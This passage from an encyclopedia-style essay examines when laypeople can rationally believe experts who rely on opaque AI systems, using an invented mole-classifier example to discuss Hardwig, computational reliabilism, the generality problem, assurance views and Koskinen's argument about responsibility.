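# Trusting experts who rely on AI they cannot fully check

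## How a layperson comes to depend on an AI system through an expert

People who consult a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser mostly believe what they hear because they lack the training to work it out themselves. Increasingly, the expert has first consulted an artificial intelligence (AI) system and cannot fully explain how it reached its result. How much of the advice the client can reasonably believe, and how firmly, is a question for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another.

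For example, a family doctor might send a patient with a suspicious mole to a skin clinic. The dermatologist there photographs the mole and runs the picture through an image classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories. The classifier labels the mole "benign". The dermatologist tells the patient that the mole is benign, and the patient goes home without a biopsy. The claim has passed from the AI system to the expert and then to a layperson, who may not know that a classifier was involved.

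Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the moles referred to this clinic are malignant, that the classifier is right in 90% of both malignant and benign cases, and that the dermatologist alone is right in 80% of cases. Among 1,000 such moles, the classifier would mislabel 100 and the dermatologist 200. The classifier would label 500 moles benign, 450 of them correctly, so a benign label would be right 90% of the time. This matches the classifier's overall accuracy only because half of the moles are malignant. If one in ten were malignant, the same classifier's benign labels would be right almost 99% of the time and its malignant labels only half the time.

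The patient, though, hears only from the dermatologist. What she tells him is right 90% of the time if she repeats every output from the classifier, and 80% of the time if she ignores it. If she overrules only some outputs, her accuracy depends on which ones.

### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers call the dermatologist's statement testimony, meaning a statement that the hearer believes on the speaker's word. The term covers street directions as well as evidence in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a speaker who asserts something as inviting the hearer to believe it and taking responsibility for its truth. The hearer can seldom check the speaker's reliability or sincerity on the spot. The entry lists reasons why accepting ordinary testimony is still usually safe: lying is risky and rarely benefits the liar,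 people who mislead others lose their reputation, and hearers have enough background knowledge to dismiss a report of a July snowstorm in Miami Beach. Background knowledge gives the patient little protection, because "benign" and "malignant" sound equally plausible to them.

A person is entitled to a belief when it meets the standards of good belief, even if the person cannot state the reasons for it. Entitlement does not guarantee truth. The patient could be entitled to believe that his mole is benign and still have one of the 50 malignant moles that the classifier labels benign.

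The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic argument that people can believe something rationally without holding the evidence for it in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He lists beliefs for which he has no evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He then considers a layperson who has not done the relevant inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of an expert's evidence and may not understand it. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim, and Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

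Hardwig finds the layperson B's reasons odd because they show that the expert A knows what he is talking about but do not support the claim itself. In his view, the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. One can object that good reasons to think an expert has evidence are themselves indirect evidence for the claim. Hardwig replies in a footnote that most of his argument still holds, as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

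Hardwig also says that appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence if the whole chain is to be sound. In the clinic, where the chain includes a classifier, it is hard to say who that is. The dermatologist has looked at the mole, but her judgment by eye is right only 80% of the time, so it cannot by itself justify the 90% confidence that the patient would take from the classifier's accuracy. Her additional evidence is the classifier's success rate, but she does not know what in this picture led to "benign". Much of the later disagreement starts with whether knowing the success rate counts as the evidence Hardwig requires, or whether the chain ends before it reaches anyone who has that evidence.

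The dermatologist is herself a layperson with respect to the classifier. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, prefer the word "non-expert" partly because it shows that the status is relative to other people. Hardwig makes a similar point about science, where experts are constantly in the layperson's position within their own fields. His example is a particle physics experiment that led to an article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. Hardwig says that either individuals can know such a result "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it.

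Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists, as the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes them, require positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, among whom the entry counts Hardwig, hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless a defeater appears, meaning information that removes or weakens the entitlement. Reductionists object that this permits gullibility, since a reader could then believe an anonymous blog simply for lack of a particular reason to doubt it. Their opponents object that the reductionist requirement is too strict, because small children could not meet it and neither could a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The patient may also struggle to meet it, because his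 reasons for believing the dermatologist are her diploma, the clinic's good name and his family doctor's referral, and nearly all of that is more testimony. Hybrid views require the hearer to have some independent reasons, though weaker ones, and the speaker to be actually reliable.

The classifier raises a new question in this old dispute. A non-reductionist has to say whether learning that a diagnosis came from an AI system is itself a defeater, or becomes one only with further information, such as evidence that the system performs poorly on skin like the patient's.

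### Opacity, reliance and trust

The standard name for the dermatologist's difficulty with the classifier is epistemic opacity, a term from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which steps are relevant depends on the kind of process and on the person. One mathematician may need a justification for a step in a proof that another finds trivial.

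Ordinary opacity is common, and effort can often remove it. The patient cannot follow the dermatologist's reasoning, but he could in principle go to medical school. A trade secret hides how software works from its buyers but not from its makers. Essential opacity cannot be removed by effort. Humphreys argues that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. In Hardwig's physics experiment, by contrast, no single author followed everything, but the work was divided among people who each understood a part. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, extend Humphreys's idea to AI systems, whose architecture and construction they describe as too complex for anyone to check every step. On their description, the classifier is opaque to its developers as well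 as to the clinic.

An opaque process can still be reliable. In the example, the classifier outperforms the dermatologist even though nobody can follow how it works. Opacity alone does not separate the two, because she could not list every step by which she sees a mole as suspicious either. A clearer difference is that the patient can hold her to account.

Many philosophers mark that difference by distinguishing trust from reliance. People rely on something when they act or form beliefs on the expectation that it will perform well. The patient relies on the clinic's camera and the dermatologist relies on the classifier, and each is disappointed if what they rely on fails. Trust is reliance on someone who can be held responsible and who can betray the person relying on them. If the dermatologist says she examined the picture carefully when she only glanced at the classifier's output, she has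 wronged the patient even if the mole is benign.

Theories of trust differ on whether a classifier can be trusted. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, sort current theories into predictive, normative and combined accounts. If trust is essentially a prediction about how someone will behave, a classifier with a good record comes close to earning it. If trust involves holding someone to a standard, it can apply to the classifier's developers but not to the classifier itself. A company that hid poor test results, for example, would betray both the clinic and its patients.

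Hardwig took up trust directly in a second paper, in 1991. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites it for the point that gathering and analysing evidence often takes too much time or money for one scientist, so much scientific knowledge depends on teams. Members of a team need their colleagues to be honest as well as competent. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* describes trust in a scientist as resting on both moral and epistemic character. The classifier's accuracy is the counterpart of a scientist's competence, but any counterpart of honesty would have to be found in the people who built, tested and sold the system.

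### What checking can mean

Someone who doubts the classifier might want to know which features of a picture it responds to and by what steps it gets from pixels to "benign". Essential opacity prevents them from fully checking this, but they can still check the classifier in other ways.

A pathologist can largely settle whether the classifier was right about a particular mole by examining tissue from it, without knowing anything about how the classifier works. But a biopsy takes time, costs money and leaves a scar, and a clinic that biopsied every patient would have little need for the classifier.

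Checking a track record means running the classifier on many moles whose biopsy results are known and counting how often it is right. The 90% in the example is such a figure. Getting it requires no insight into the program, but it describes a group of cases and does not show whether the classifier is wrong about this patient's mole. The figure also holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones. A different camera or mix of patients could change it without anyone at the clinic noticing. The patient cannot do any of these checks himself. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users of computational systems, and the people affected by those systems, have to rely mainly on certification by others.

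Relying on AI is much easier when a single output can be checked completely, as in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

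The paper came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. According to the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the Lean version has no gaps and assumes only the three standard axioms, and two external checking programs accepted its main theorems. Nobody needs to know how the model found the construction, because the written proof contains the whole argument for the result. Human readers have long checked proofs on the same basis, but more slowly and less reliably. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that verifying Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months of painstaking work. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to the invariant subspace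 problem, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it.

Some dependence on people remains even here. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, and Anthropic's own files list small differences between the formal version and the paper. But outsiders can make that comparison themselves. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how a group not involved in the original work rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem. The auditors also removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed, as it should. A layperson who accepts the result still takes the auditors' word for this,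 but anyone with the skill can repeat what they did.

The word "benign" comes with no such proof, and neither does most of what experts pass on from AI systems. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, but has no way to establish beforehand that a judge will find the argument built on it convincing. A financial forecast can eventually be checked, but only after the saver has had to choose. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound. If a system gives a fund a 70% chance of beating the market and the fund falls short, the 70% estimate may still have been sound.

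### Three answers

Philosophers have answered the patient's question in three main ways. On the first view, a reliable chain is enough. If what reaches the patient is true often enough, he is entitled to believe it even though nobody can explain the output. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, is a developed version of this view. On the second view, which draws on an argument by the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, reliability is not enough unless someone can answer for the AI system's contribution. On the third, laypeople need their own evidence that the expert deserves belief, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between experts might provide some.

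Suppose the dermatologist merely reads "benign" off the screen, the manufacturer disclaims all responsibility, and the patient doesn't know that a classifier was involved. If a reliable chain is enough, the patient can reasonably believe her, given that 90% reliability is good enough for the purpose. If someone must be answerable for the result, it is unclear whether the dermatologist can vouch for one she did not work out. If the patient needs evidence of his own, what he knows about the dermatologist may not justify relying on a system he has never heard of.

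Which of them is right depends partly on how far the patient should set aside his doubts in favor of the expert's judgment, and how far the expert should set aside hers in favor of the classifier's output. It also depends on whether errors cancel out or accumulate between the classifier and the patient, and on how it affects the patient to hear a 90% chance reported only as "benign". Other questions need evidence from practice, such as how often experts catch an AI system's errors and what a patient could find out by asking about the classifier.

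## The view that a reliable chain is enough

The simplest defence of the patient's belief is that the chain behind it usually produces true beliefs. Similarly, someone who sees a bus coming is entitled to believe it without knowing anything about retinas, because people with healthy eyes rarely misidentify a bus in daylight. Goldman developed this idea into a general theory, process reliabilism, in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to describe the process or prove that it is reliable, so justification in this sense is a form of entitlement.

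Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations and called their version computational reliabilism. They accept that most simulations are essentially opaque, but deny that this makes it wrong to believe the results. Mathematicians, similarly, cannot check a claim about all the natural numbers one by one, so they rely on general methods such as proof by induction. For computers, Durán and Formanek look for evidence from outside the program that it works.

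*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medical AI. It repeats the original definition, under which a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than a lucky system's. Suppose two classifiers have each labelled the same five moles correctly. One is right 90% of the time, while the other guesses at random and had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Their records are identical, but the next label has a 90% chance of being right if it comes from the first classifier and a 50% chance if it comes from the second. Reliability is therefore a tendency rather than a run of successes. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes it as what a process would usually deliver over an appropriate range of cases.

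Many people would rather have an explanation than a success rate. An explanation program could, for instance, colour the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. Durán and Jongsma object that such a program is opaque too. The dermatologist would need a reason to believe that its colours match what the classifier did, and explaining the program in turn would only postpone the problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites some experimental support for this worry, in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations of networks that had received no training. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as further evidence of reliability, but they do not think it can replace the other evidence.

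### Evidence that a classifier is reliable

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence, which later work calls reliability indicators: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge.

Verification compares a program's output with known answers, and validation compares it with real-world data. An engineer might verify that the mole software resizes pictures correctly and never swaps its two labels. To validate it, the supplier would compare its labels with biopsy results, using only moles left out of its training.

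Robustness analysis looks for results that depend on an incidental feature of the model. A tester could rotate the picture, dim the light or add a little noise, and see whether "benign" changes to "malignant". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a classifier that told huskies from wolves by irrelevant features such as snow in the background. A mole classifier could make the same mistake if the doctors who supplied its training pictures had tended to photograph worrying moles beside a ruler. It would do well when validated on pictures from the same doctors, but badly at a clinic that didn't use rulers.

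A history of implementations covers methods as well as finished products. Engineers tend to keep techniques that work and drop those that fail. Durán's cautionary example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses while showing operators cryptic error messages. For the mole classifier, the history would include how well similar networks have done on other medical images and what went wrong with earlier versions in other clinics.

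Durán and Jongsma give most attention to expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on it. Specialists decide whether a biopsy or a colleague's opinion counts as the right answer, which kinds of mole to leave out, and how many false alarms to accept for each melanoma caught. The dermatologist also contributes expert knowledge. For example, she may know that the developers never tested the classifier on moles under a fingernail.

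Durán says the weight of these indicators varies with the context, and he leaves open what to do when they conflict. No formula combines them into a verdict, so two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the classifier is reliable enough.

Durán argues more firmly that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When they retrained it with random labels, its performance fell to chance, which suggested that it had originally found a real pattern. Durán argues that the network's output still does not justify anyone in believing that a given person is a criminal. What counts as criminal depends on laws and social circumstances,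 and no accepted theory connects these with facial features such as the curve of the mouth.

A strict reliabilist might find this puzzling, since a network that sorted new faces correctly would seem to meet reliabilism's only requirement. The best answer is probably that background theory helps to show whether success on one set of pictures will carry over to the next. Dermatologists know that irregular borders and uneven colour often go with melanoma, so they have some reason to expect that a classifier that detects these features will work on next month's patients. No comparable theory supports the face classifier. On this reading, scientific theory and expert debate are further evidence of reliability. If Durán instead means them as separate requirements, a reliable chain is not enough.

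An accurate output can still mislead a doctor who misunderstands what it measures. Durán describes a network that predicted risk for pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but doctors expected a prediction of risk under the same care for everyone, and the figures reflected differences in the care patients had received. A doctor who took "low-risk" to mean "safe to send home" would have been wrong.

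Durán and Jongsma, who hold this view, also limit it. They argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result without justifying her in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors concerned with safety could respond differently to its prediction, as some would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, a patient who is justified in believing that his mole is benign might still reasonably ask for a biopsy if a one-in-ten chance of cancer worries him more than a scar.

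### Experts as black boxes

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, adds that laypeople have always depended on reasoning they cannot follow. To fully explain her thinking to the patient, the dermatologist would have to give him something like her own medical training, yet nobody thinks him foolish for accepting her judgment without it. Ross's explanation is that he can rely on her without understanding her reasoning because examining boards and licensing bodies check doctors and can strike them off, and because doctors who trained separately usually reach the same conclusions.

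Ross argues that neither safeguard depends on the expert being human, so both could be adapted to opaque AI. Standards bodies could certify a mole classifier for a particular use, and other classifiers with different designs and training pictures could provide the equivalent of a second opinion. If a patient may reasonably believe a dermatologist whose reasoning he cannot follow, then the dermatologist may reasonably believe a classifier whose reasoning she cannot follow, provided it has comparable safeguards.

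Ross recognises that this proviso is demanding. She adapts Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer, and would allow opaque AI in serious matters only where a transparent method could not do the job equally well. The invented mole classifier might qualify, since it outperforms the dermatologist, but only if no transparent program matches it. Ross thinks that many systems already in use would fail her conditions. She also admits that licensing bodies earned their standing over a long history that AI certification lacks. She suggests counting that history in training epochs (complete passes through the training data) instead of years. She calls the idea speculative, and it is not very convincing, because a thousand passes through the same pictures are little evidence of how a classifier will do with new patients.

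The analogy is weakest when the patient has a question. As Hatherley points out, human experts can answer questions about why they judged two similar cases differently. The patient can ask his dermatologist why she worries about this mole when she dismissed a similar one last year, and her answer may expose a mistake. Even with a certificate, the dermatologist cannot question the classifier this way. She also cannot hold it responsible, which is why critics object that reliability alone does not amount to trust.

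### Passing on what one does not know

Ross's analogy supports each link of the chain separately, but it does not show that the patient gains knowledge when both links are opaque. According to a traditional principle about testimony, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, quotes a parallel principle from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that the hearer's belief is justified by testimony only if the speaker's belief is justified. Lackey states these principles to reject them.

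Experts who rely on AI they cannot fully check often pose no problem for the reliabilist. If the classifier is reliable and the dermatologist believes its label, then by the reliabilist's standard her belief is justified, and she can pass it on to the patient. A 90% success rate may be too low for knowledge, but a better classifier would fix that. A dermatologist who doesn't believe the label is a harder case. Suppose she privately thinks such programs are worthless, but the clinic requires her to report the label. She tells the patient that his mole is benign, but she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

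Lackey's best-known counterexample has the same structure. A deeply religious teacher believes that the theory of evolution is false. But she thinks she should teach whatever the evidence supports best, so she prepares her lessons from good library books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her. Lackey concludes that they know something their teacher does not, because what she says is reliable even though her beliefs on the subject are not. If Lackey is right, the sceptical dermatologist's disbelief need not stop her patient from gaining knowledge.

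But the teacher's books go back to scientists who know that humans evolved, so a defender of the old principle can retreat to the weaker claim that somebody in the chain must know. That person is hard to find in the clinic. The pathologists who examined the training moles knew about those moles, and the developers may know how often the classifier succeeds, but none of them has seen this patient's mole. If the patient comes to know that it is benign, he may be the only person in the chain who does. Lackey's example shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks, but not that knowledge can come out of a chain in which nobody had it.

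A reliabilist needs another argument for that, and can draw one from ordinary instruments. A nurse who distrusts a digital thermometer may still read out "38.5" as the rules require. If the thermometer is accurate, it seems natural to say that the patient now knows his temperature, although nobody knew it before him. Someone does know that thermometers of this kind work, and why. With the classifier, people may know from its validation results that it works without being able to explain how. A reliabilist will say that this is enough. Hardwig's demand for someone who holds the evidence would then be met in two parts, with the testers holding evidence about the classifier in general and the classifier supplying the label for this mole. Whether the general evidence applies to this label depends on whether the tests covered moles like this one.

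Greco accepts that people can learn from speakers in several ways, but he thinks transmission proper is distinctive. One of his examples is a doctor who tells a patient that his lab results are negative. The patient can simply believe her, without the effort of finding out for himself. A customer cannot do the same when a used-car salesman says a car has never been in an accident, even if the salesman knows it is true.

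To explain the contrast, Greco describes groups of people who share information for common purposes. Such a group needs strict standards for accepting new information but can use looser ones for passing it around, just as it is harder to get into a military base than to move around inside it. Transmission happens when someone who knows information the group has already accepted passes it to someone who needs it. The salesman's claim has not yet met the strict standards, so the customer has to check it. Greco does not say that all knowledge from testimony comes by transmission, so he can allow that Lackey's pupils know about evolution.

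His picture is useful for the clinic. "This mole is benign" is new information when the classifier produces it, so somebody should check it at the gate. A reliabilist can reply that the supplier and the clinic did this in advance, when the supplier validated the classifier and the clinic approved it, as laboratories approve a blood analyser before using it on patients. That reply is fair if the checks were thorough. But if the clinic merely bought the software and the dermatologist reads out the label, the claim has passed the gate unchecked. The patient will not notice, because people reasonably assume that someone has already checked what they hear in a consulting room.

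### Reliable for which patients?

A reliabilist has to say which cases to count when measuring reliability. The classifier's label for the patient's mole can be grouped with all its other labels, with its labels at this clinic or with its labels for people with his skin tone. The classifier's success rate may differ between these groups. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem.

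Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supplier tested the classifier on 900 moles on light skin and 100 on dark skin. It labelled 828 of the moles on light skin correctly (92%), but only 72 of those on dark skin (72%), so its overall accuracy was still 90%. If the dermatologist is right in 80% of cases whatever the patient's skin tone, the classifier is more accurate than she is overall and for light-skinned patients, but less accurate for dark-skinned ones. A dark-skinned patient who relies on the overall figure will think the label is much more reliable than it is.

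Hatherley uses this kind of variation to argue against computational reliabilism. One can compare the reliability of a doctor and an AI system across the whole population, a local community, a protected group or the people with a particular disease. One comparison may favour the doctor and another the AI system, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer either comparison. He concludes that the theory does not yet tell doctors what to do when they disagree with an AI system, because it is seldom clear which is more reliable.

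Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, cite the philosophers James Beebe and Juan Comesaña for reliabilist answers to classic objections. Beebe proposes using the broadest class that no statistically relevant factor divides further. Skin tone changes the error rate in the example, so it divides the class, and the dark-skinned patient's figure is 72%. Comesaña instead ties the class to the evidence on which a person bases the belief. The patient's evidence is that his dermatologist said "benign", and she says that to patients of every skin tone, so this proposal seems to bring back a figure close to the overall one. Beebe's answer looks better here, because it doesn't let good results for other people make up for poor results for people like this patient.

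But Beebe's answer is difficult to apply in full. Age, the position of the mole and the make of camera may also matter, and every division leaves fewer cases. With 100 moles on dark skin and 72 correct labels, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 80%, so it is not quite certain that the dermatologist does better. If only three of those moles were on the soles of the feet and the classifier got all three right, that would be very weak evidence, because a program that guessed at random would do as well one time in eight. If the class is narrowed until it contains only cases exactly like this one, a program that always gives the same label to the same picture will be either always right or always wrong.

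In practice, testers can only compare groups that they have reason to think matter and that contain enough cases to measure. This does not solve the philosophical problem, but it makes a single overall figure hard to defend when someone knows that one group fares worse. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgment of local doctors. This is weaker evidence than a count of errors, because the system could disagree with local doctors and still be right. But it does show that doctors in Copenhagen could not be confident in the system simply because doctors in New York were.

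### Reliable for how long?

Past success is also a poor guide if the patients or the software have changed since. Hatherley describes several ways the data a system receives can drift from its training data. A hospital may replace its record software, or wealthier people may move into the area and bring different diseases. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many worried people to see their doctors. If that happened with melanoma, a smaller share of the moles examined at the clinic would be malignant, and a larger share of the classifier's "malignant" labels would be false alarms, even though the classifier had not changed.

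Unchanged software can also fail when its surroundings change. Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had a long record of success on Ariane 4. That record was genuine, but it didn't show that the software would work on Ariane 5, which flew differently. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

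Developers can retrain a classifier on recent data to keep up with such changes, but its old record is then partly that of a different program. New training data sometimes lowers a system's accuracy, overall or for the group it already served worst. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the copies may label the same picture differently. Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity, meaning that users cannot tell why the new version treats a case differently from the old one.

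An update can cause trouble even when it makes an AI system more accurate overall. Hatherley mentions a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old mole classifier was right about 900 of 1,000 moles, the new one is right about 930, and the score is 95%. The new version then gets 855 of those 900 moles right, along with 75 of the 100 that the old version got wrong. But it misclassifies the other 45 moles that the old version got right, and the dermatologist may have learned to accept the classifier's label on exactly those kinds of mole. Hatherley cites experiments in which people and AI together performed much worse after an update and recovered only as the users learned how the new system behaved.

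The reliabilist replies that none of this counts against relying on a process while it is reliable. If reliability is a tendency across a range of cases, a change in the program or the patients calls for new evidence about that tendency. Ferrario and colleagues accordingly treat version control, monitoring and fresh tests after updates as part of what makes a system reliable over time. This seems right, but it makes the view more demanding than it first appeared, because a clinic cannot validate a classifier once and then rely on it indefinitely.

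### Measuring the expert and the AI together

The patient hears only the dermatologist's interpretation of the AI system's label, so Ferrario and colleagues apply reliabilism to the dermatologist and the system together. In their version, a third party such as a patient is justified in believing the joint result if and only if a reliable interaction between the human and the AI system produced it.

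An expert using AI can be more or less reliable than either the expert or the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student, Jack, who uses an error-prone chatbot for his exercises but tests its steps and compares them with his textbook. His classmate Lloyd has some reason to accept the answers because Jack has a record of catching the chatbot's mistakes. But Ferrario and colleagues also cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on prediction tasks, on average, than the better of the two alone. A supplier's accuracy figure for the AI therefore can't replace a record of how well the particular expert performs with it. Clinical trials can supply only part of that record, since they involve other doctors and patients.

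On this view, local and current error rates for the dermatologist and the classifier working together would settle the matter. Ferrario and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for organisations that covers the error rates of the human alone, the AI alone and both together, separate figures for relevant groups of patients, the rules for handling disagreements, and how the organisation tests updates. On a strict reliabilist account, the patient's entitlement depends on whether the pair is in fact reliable, not on whether anyone has filled in the checklist. But without such figures nobody, including the dermatologist, can tell whether the patient has that entitlement.

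A single error rate would also not show how serious the errors are. Humphreys, who introduced the term epistemic opacity, has argued that one sufficiently bad error can be reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the statistics. If the classifier called an obvious melanoma benign, the clinic would rightly worry, however little the error rate changed. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the reliability indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that experts can set conditions in advance for suspending or revising their confidence. That is sensible advice for a clinic, but it is a less satisfying defence of the theory if people find the missing indicator only after a serious error.

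The figures are hard to get in the cases that matter most to the patient. When the dermatologist tells him that his mole is benign, he goes home without a biopsy, so the clinic doesn't learn whether she was right. A clinic that counted only the moles it biopsied would find its false alarms but overlook its missed cancers. It could instead biopsy a random sample of the moles it believes to be benign, but that means cutting people who probably don't need it. Or it could follow patients for some years, but by then the supplier may have replaced the software.

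It would also need many cases. If the pair misses about 10% of malignant moles, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes results from roughly 860 malignant moles, or more than 1,700 moles at a clinic where half are malignant. If one patient in ten has dark skin, an equally precise estimate for dark-skinned patients would take more than 17,000 moles. Clinics could pool their results to reach these numbers sooner, but the doctors, cameras and patients in the pool would be less like this clinic's.

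## The view that someone must answer for the AI

Even without an error rate for the dermatologist and the classifier together, the patient has the dermatologist's word that his mole is benign, and he can complain about her if she lacked good grounds for saying so. On one account of testimony, this recourse is part of what entitles him to believe her, as well as a consolation if she is wrong.

### Giving one's word

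The philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman each defended this account, known as the assurance view, in 2005. Moran uses an example from Paul Grice, in which someone could show a man a photograph of his wife with her lover or draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would be evidence of the affair even if the man had found it on the floor, but the drawing gives him a reason to believe in the affair only because someone uses it to tell him about it. Moran thinks that telling in words works like the drawing. The speaker makes herself answerable for the truth of what she says, and the hearer's reason to believe her depends on her having done so.

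Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who accepts the invitation can be entitled to believe what the speaker says if she is trustworthy and he has no good reason to doubt her. A hearer who refuses it slights the speaker, but a person can ignore a thermometer without slighting anyone.

On this view, the classifier's label can be evidence, as a photograph can, but it is not a person's assurance that something is true. The dermatologist gives that assurance when she says "Your mole is benign". If she instead says "The program labels it benign, and I can't tell you why", she vouches only for what appeared on the screen. If she repeats every label, her choice of sentence doesn't change how likely the mole is to be benign, but she answers for much less when she uses the second.

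Lackey objects that an eavesdropper can learn as much as the person addressed. If the patient's wife overhears the diagnosis from the corridor, she seems to have as good a reason to believe it as he does, although the dermatologist gave her no assurance. Lackey also points out that a sincere assurance from an incompetent speaker is no reason to think a claim true. Moran can accept much of this, because he never held that any assurance will do; the speaker has to be in a position to give it. An assurance from such a speaker adds a person who can say what her grounds are and who must withdraw the claim if she has none. That protects the wife as well as the patient. Moran's condition also means that the dermatologist's assurance gives them little reason to believe the diagnosis if she is in no position to give it, and it is doubtful whether anyone can vouch for a label that nobody can explain.

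### Koskinen's argument

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) raises this doubt about scientists who use AI in their research. She starts from Hardwig's point that members of a research team have to trust one another, because none of them can vouch for everything the team produces. She calls this the necessary trust view and finds it convincing.

The trust Koskinen describes is partly moral. Scientists count on their colleagues not to invent data or steal ideas, and also to make acceptable value judgments, a point she takes from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. For instance, anyone who sorts tissue samples into "diseased" and "healthy" must decide what to do with the doubtful ones, trading missed cases against false alarms. A colleague can answer for such a decision, so this kind of trust makes sense only towards people who can be held responsible.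 It also needs grounds, which scientists provide by training one another, reviewing each other's papers and documenting their work so that others can check it later.

On this view, scientists can justifiably rely on an instrument as long as somebody understands it. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, which involves trusting its engineers and builders. Similarly, a biologist who knows no optics can use a microscope because its makers know how it works and can answer for its design. Koskinen allows that a climber may feel something like trust in her rope, but whether a scientist is justified in relying on an instrument is a separate question that depends on the people responsible for it.

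Those people are missing when the AI is essentially opaque. Even the developers of an image classifier cannot fully follow how it arrives at a label, so Koskinen infers that nobody can take "full, informed responsibility" for the value-laden choices that arise inside it. Scientists depend on the classifier much as they would on a colleague, but without the accountability that makes depending on a colleague acceptable.

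She concludes that the necessary trust view conflicts with the current use of AI in science, and that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how such science produces knowledge. She does not tell scientists to stop using opaque AI, and she does not object to it when it merely suggests hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. She also thinks computational reliabilism describes well how scientists justify their use of opaque programs, but that it gives responsibility no role.

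One of her examples shows why the missing understanding matters. Researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers label any picture containing it as a toaster. Nobody is entirely sure why it works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious mistake that looked less absurd.

### Whether responsibility requires understanding

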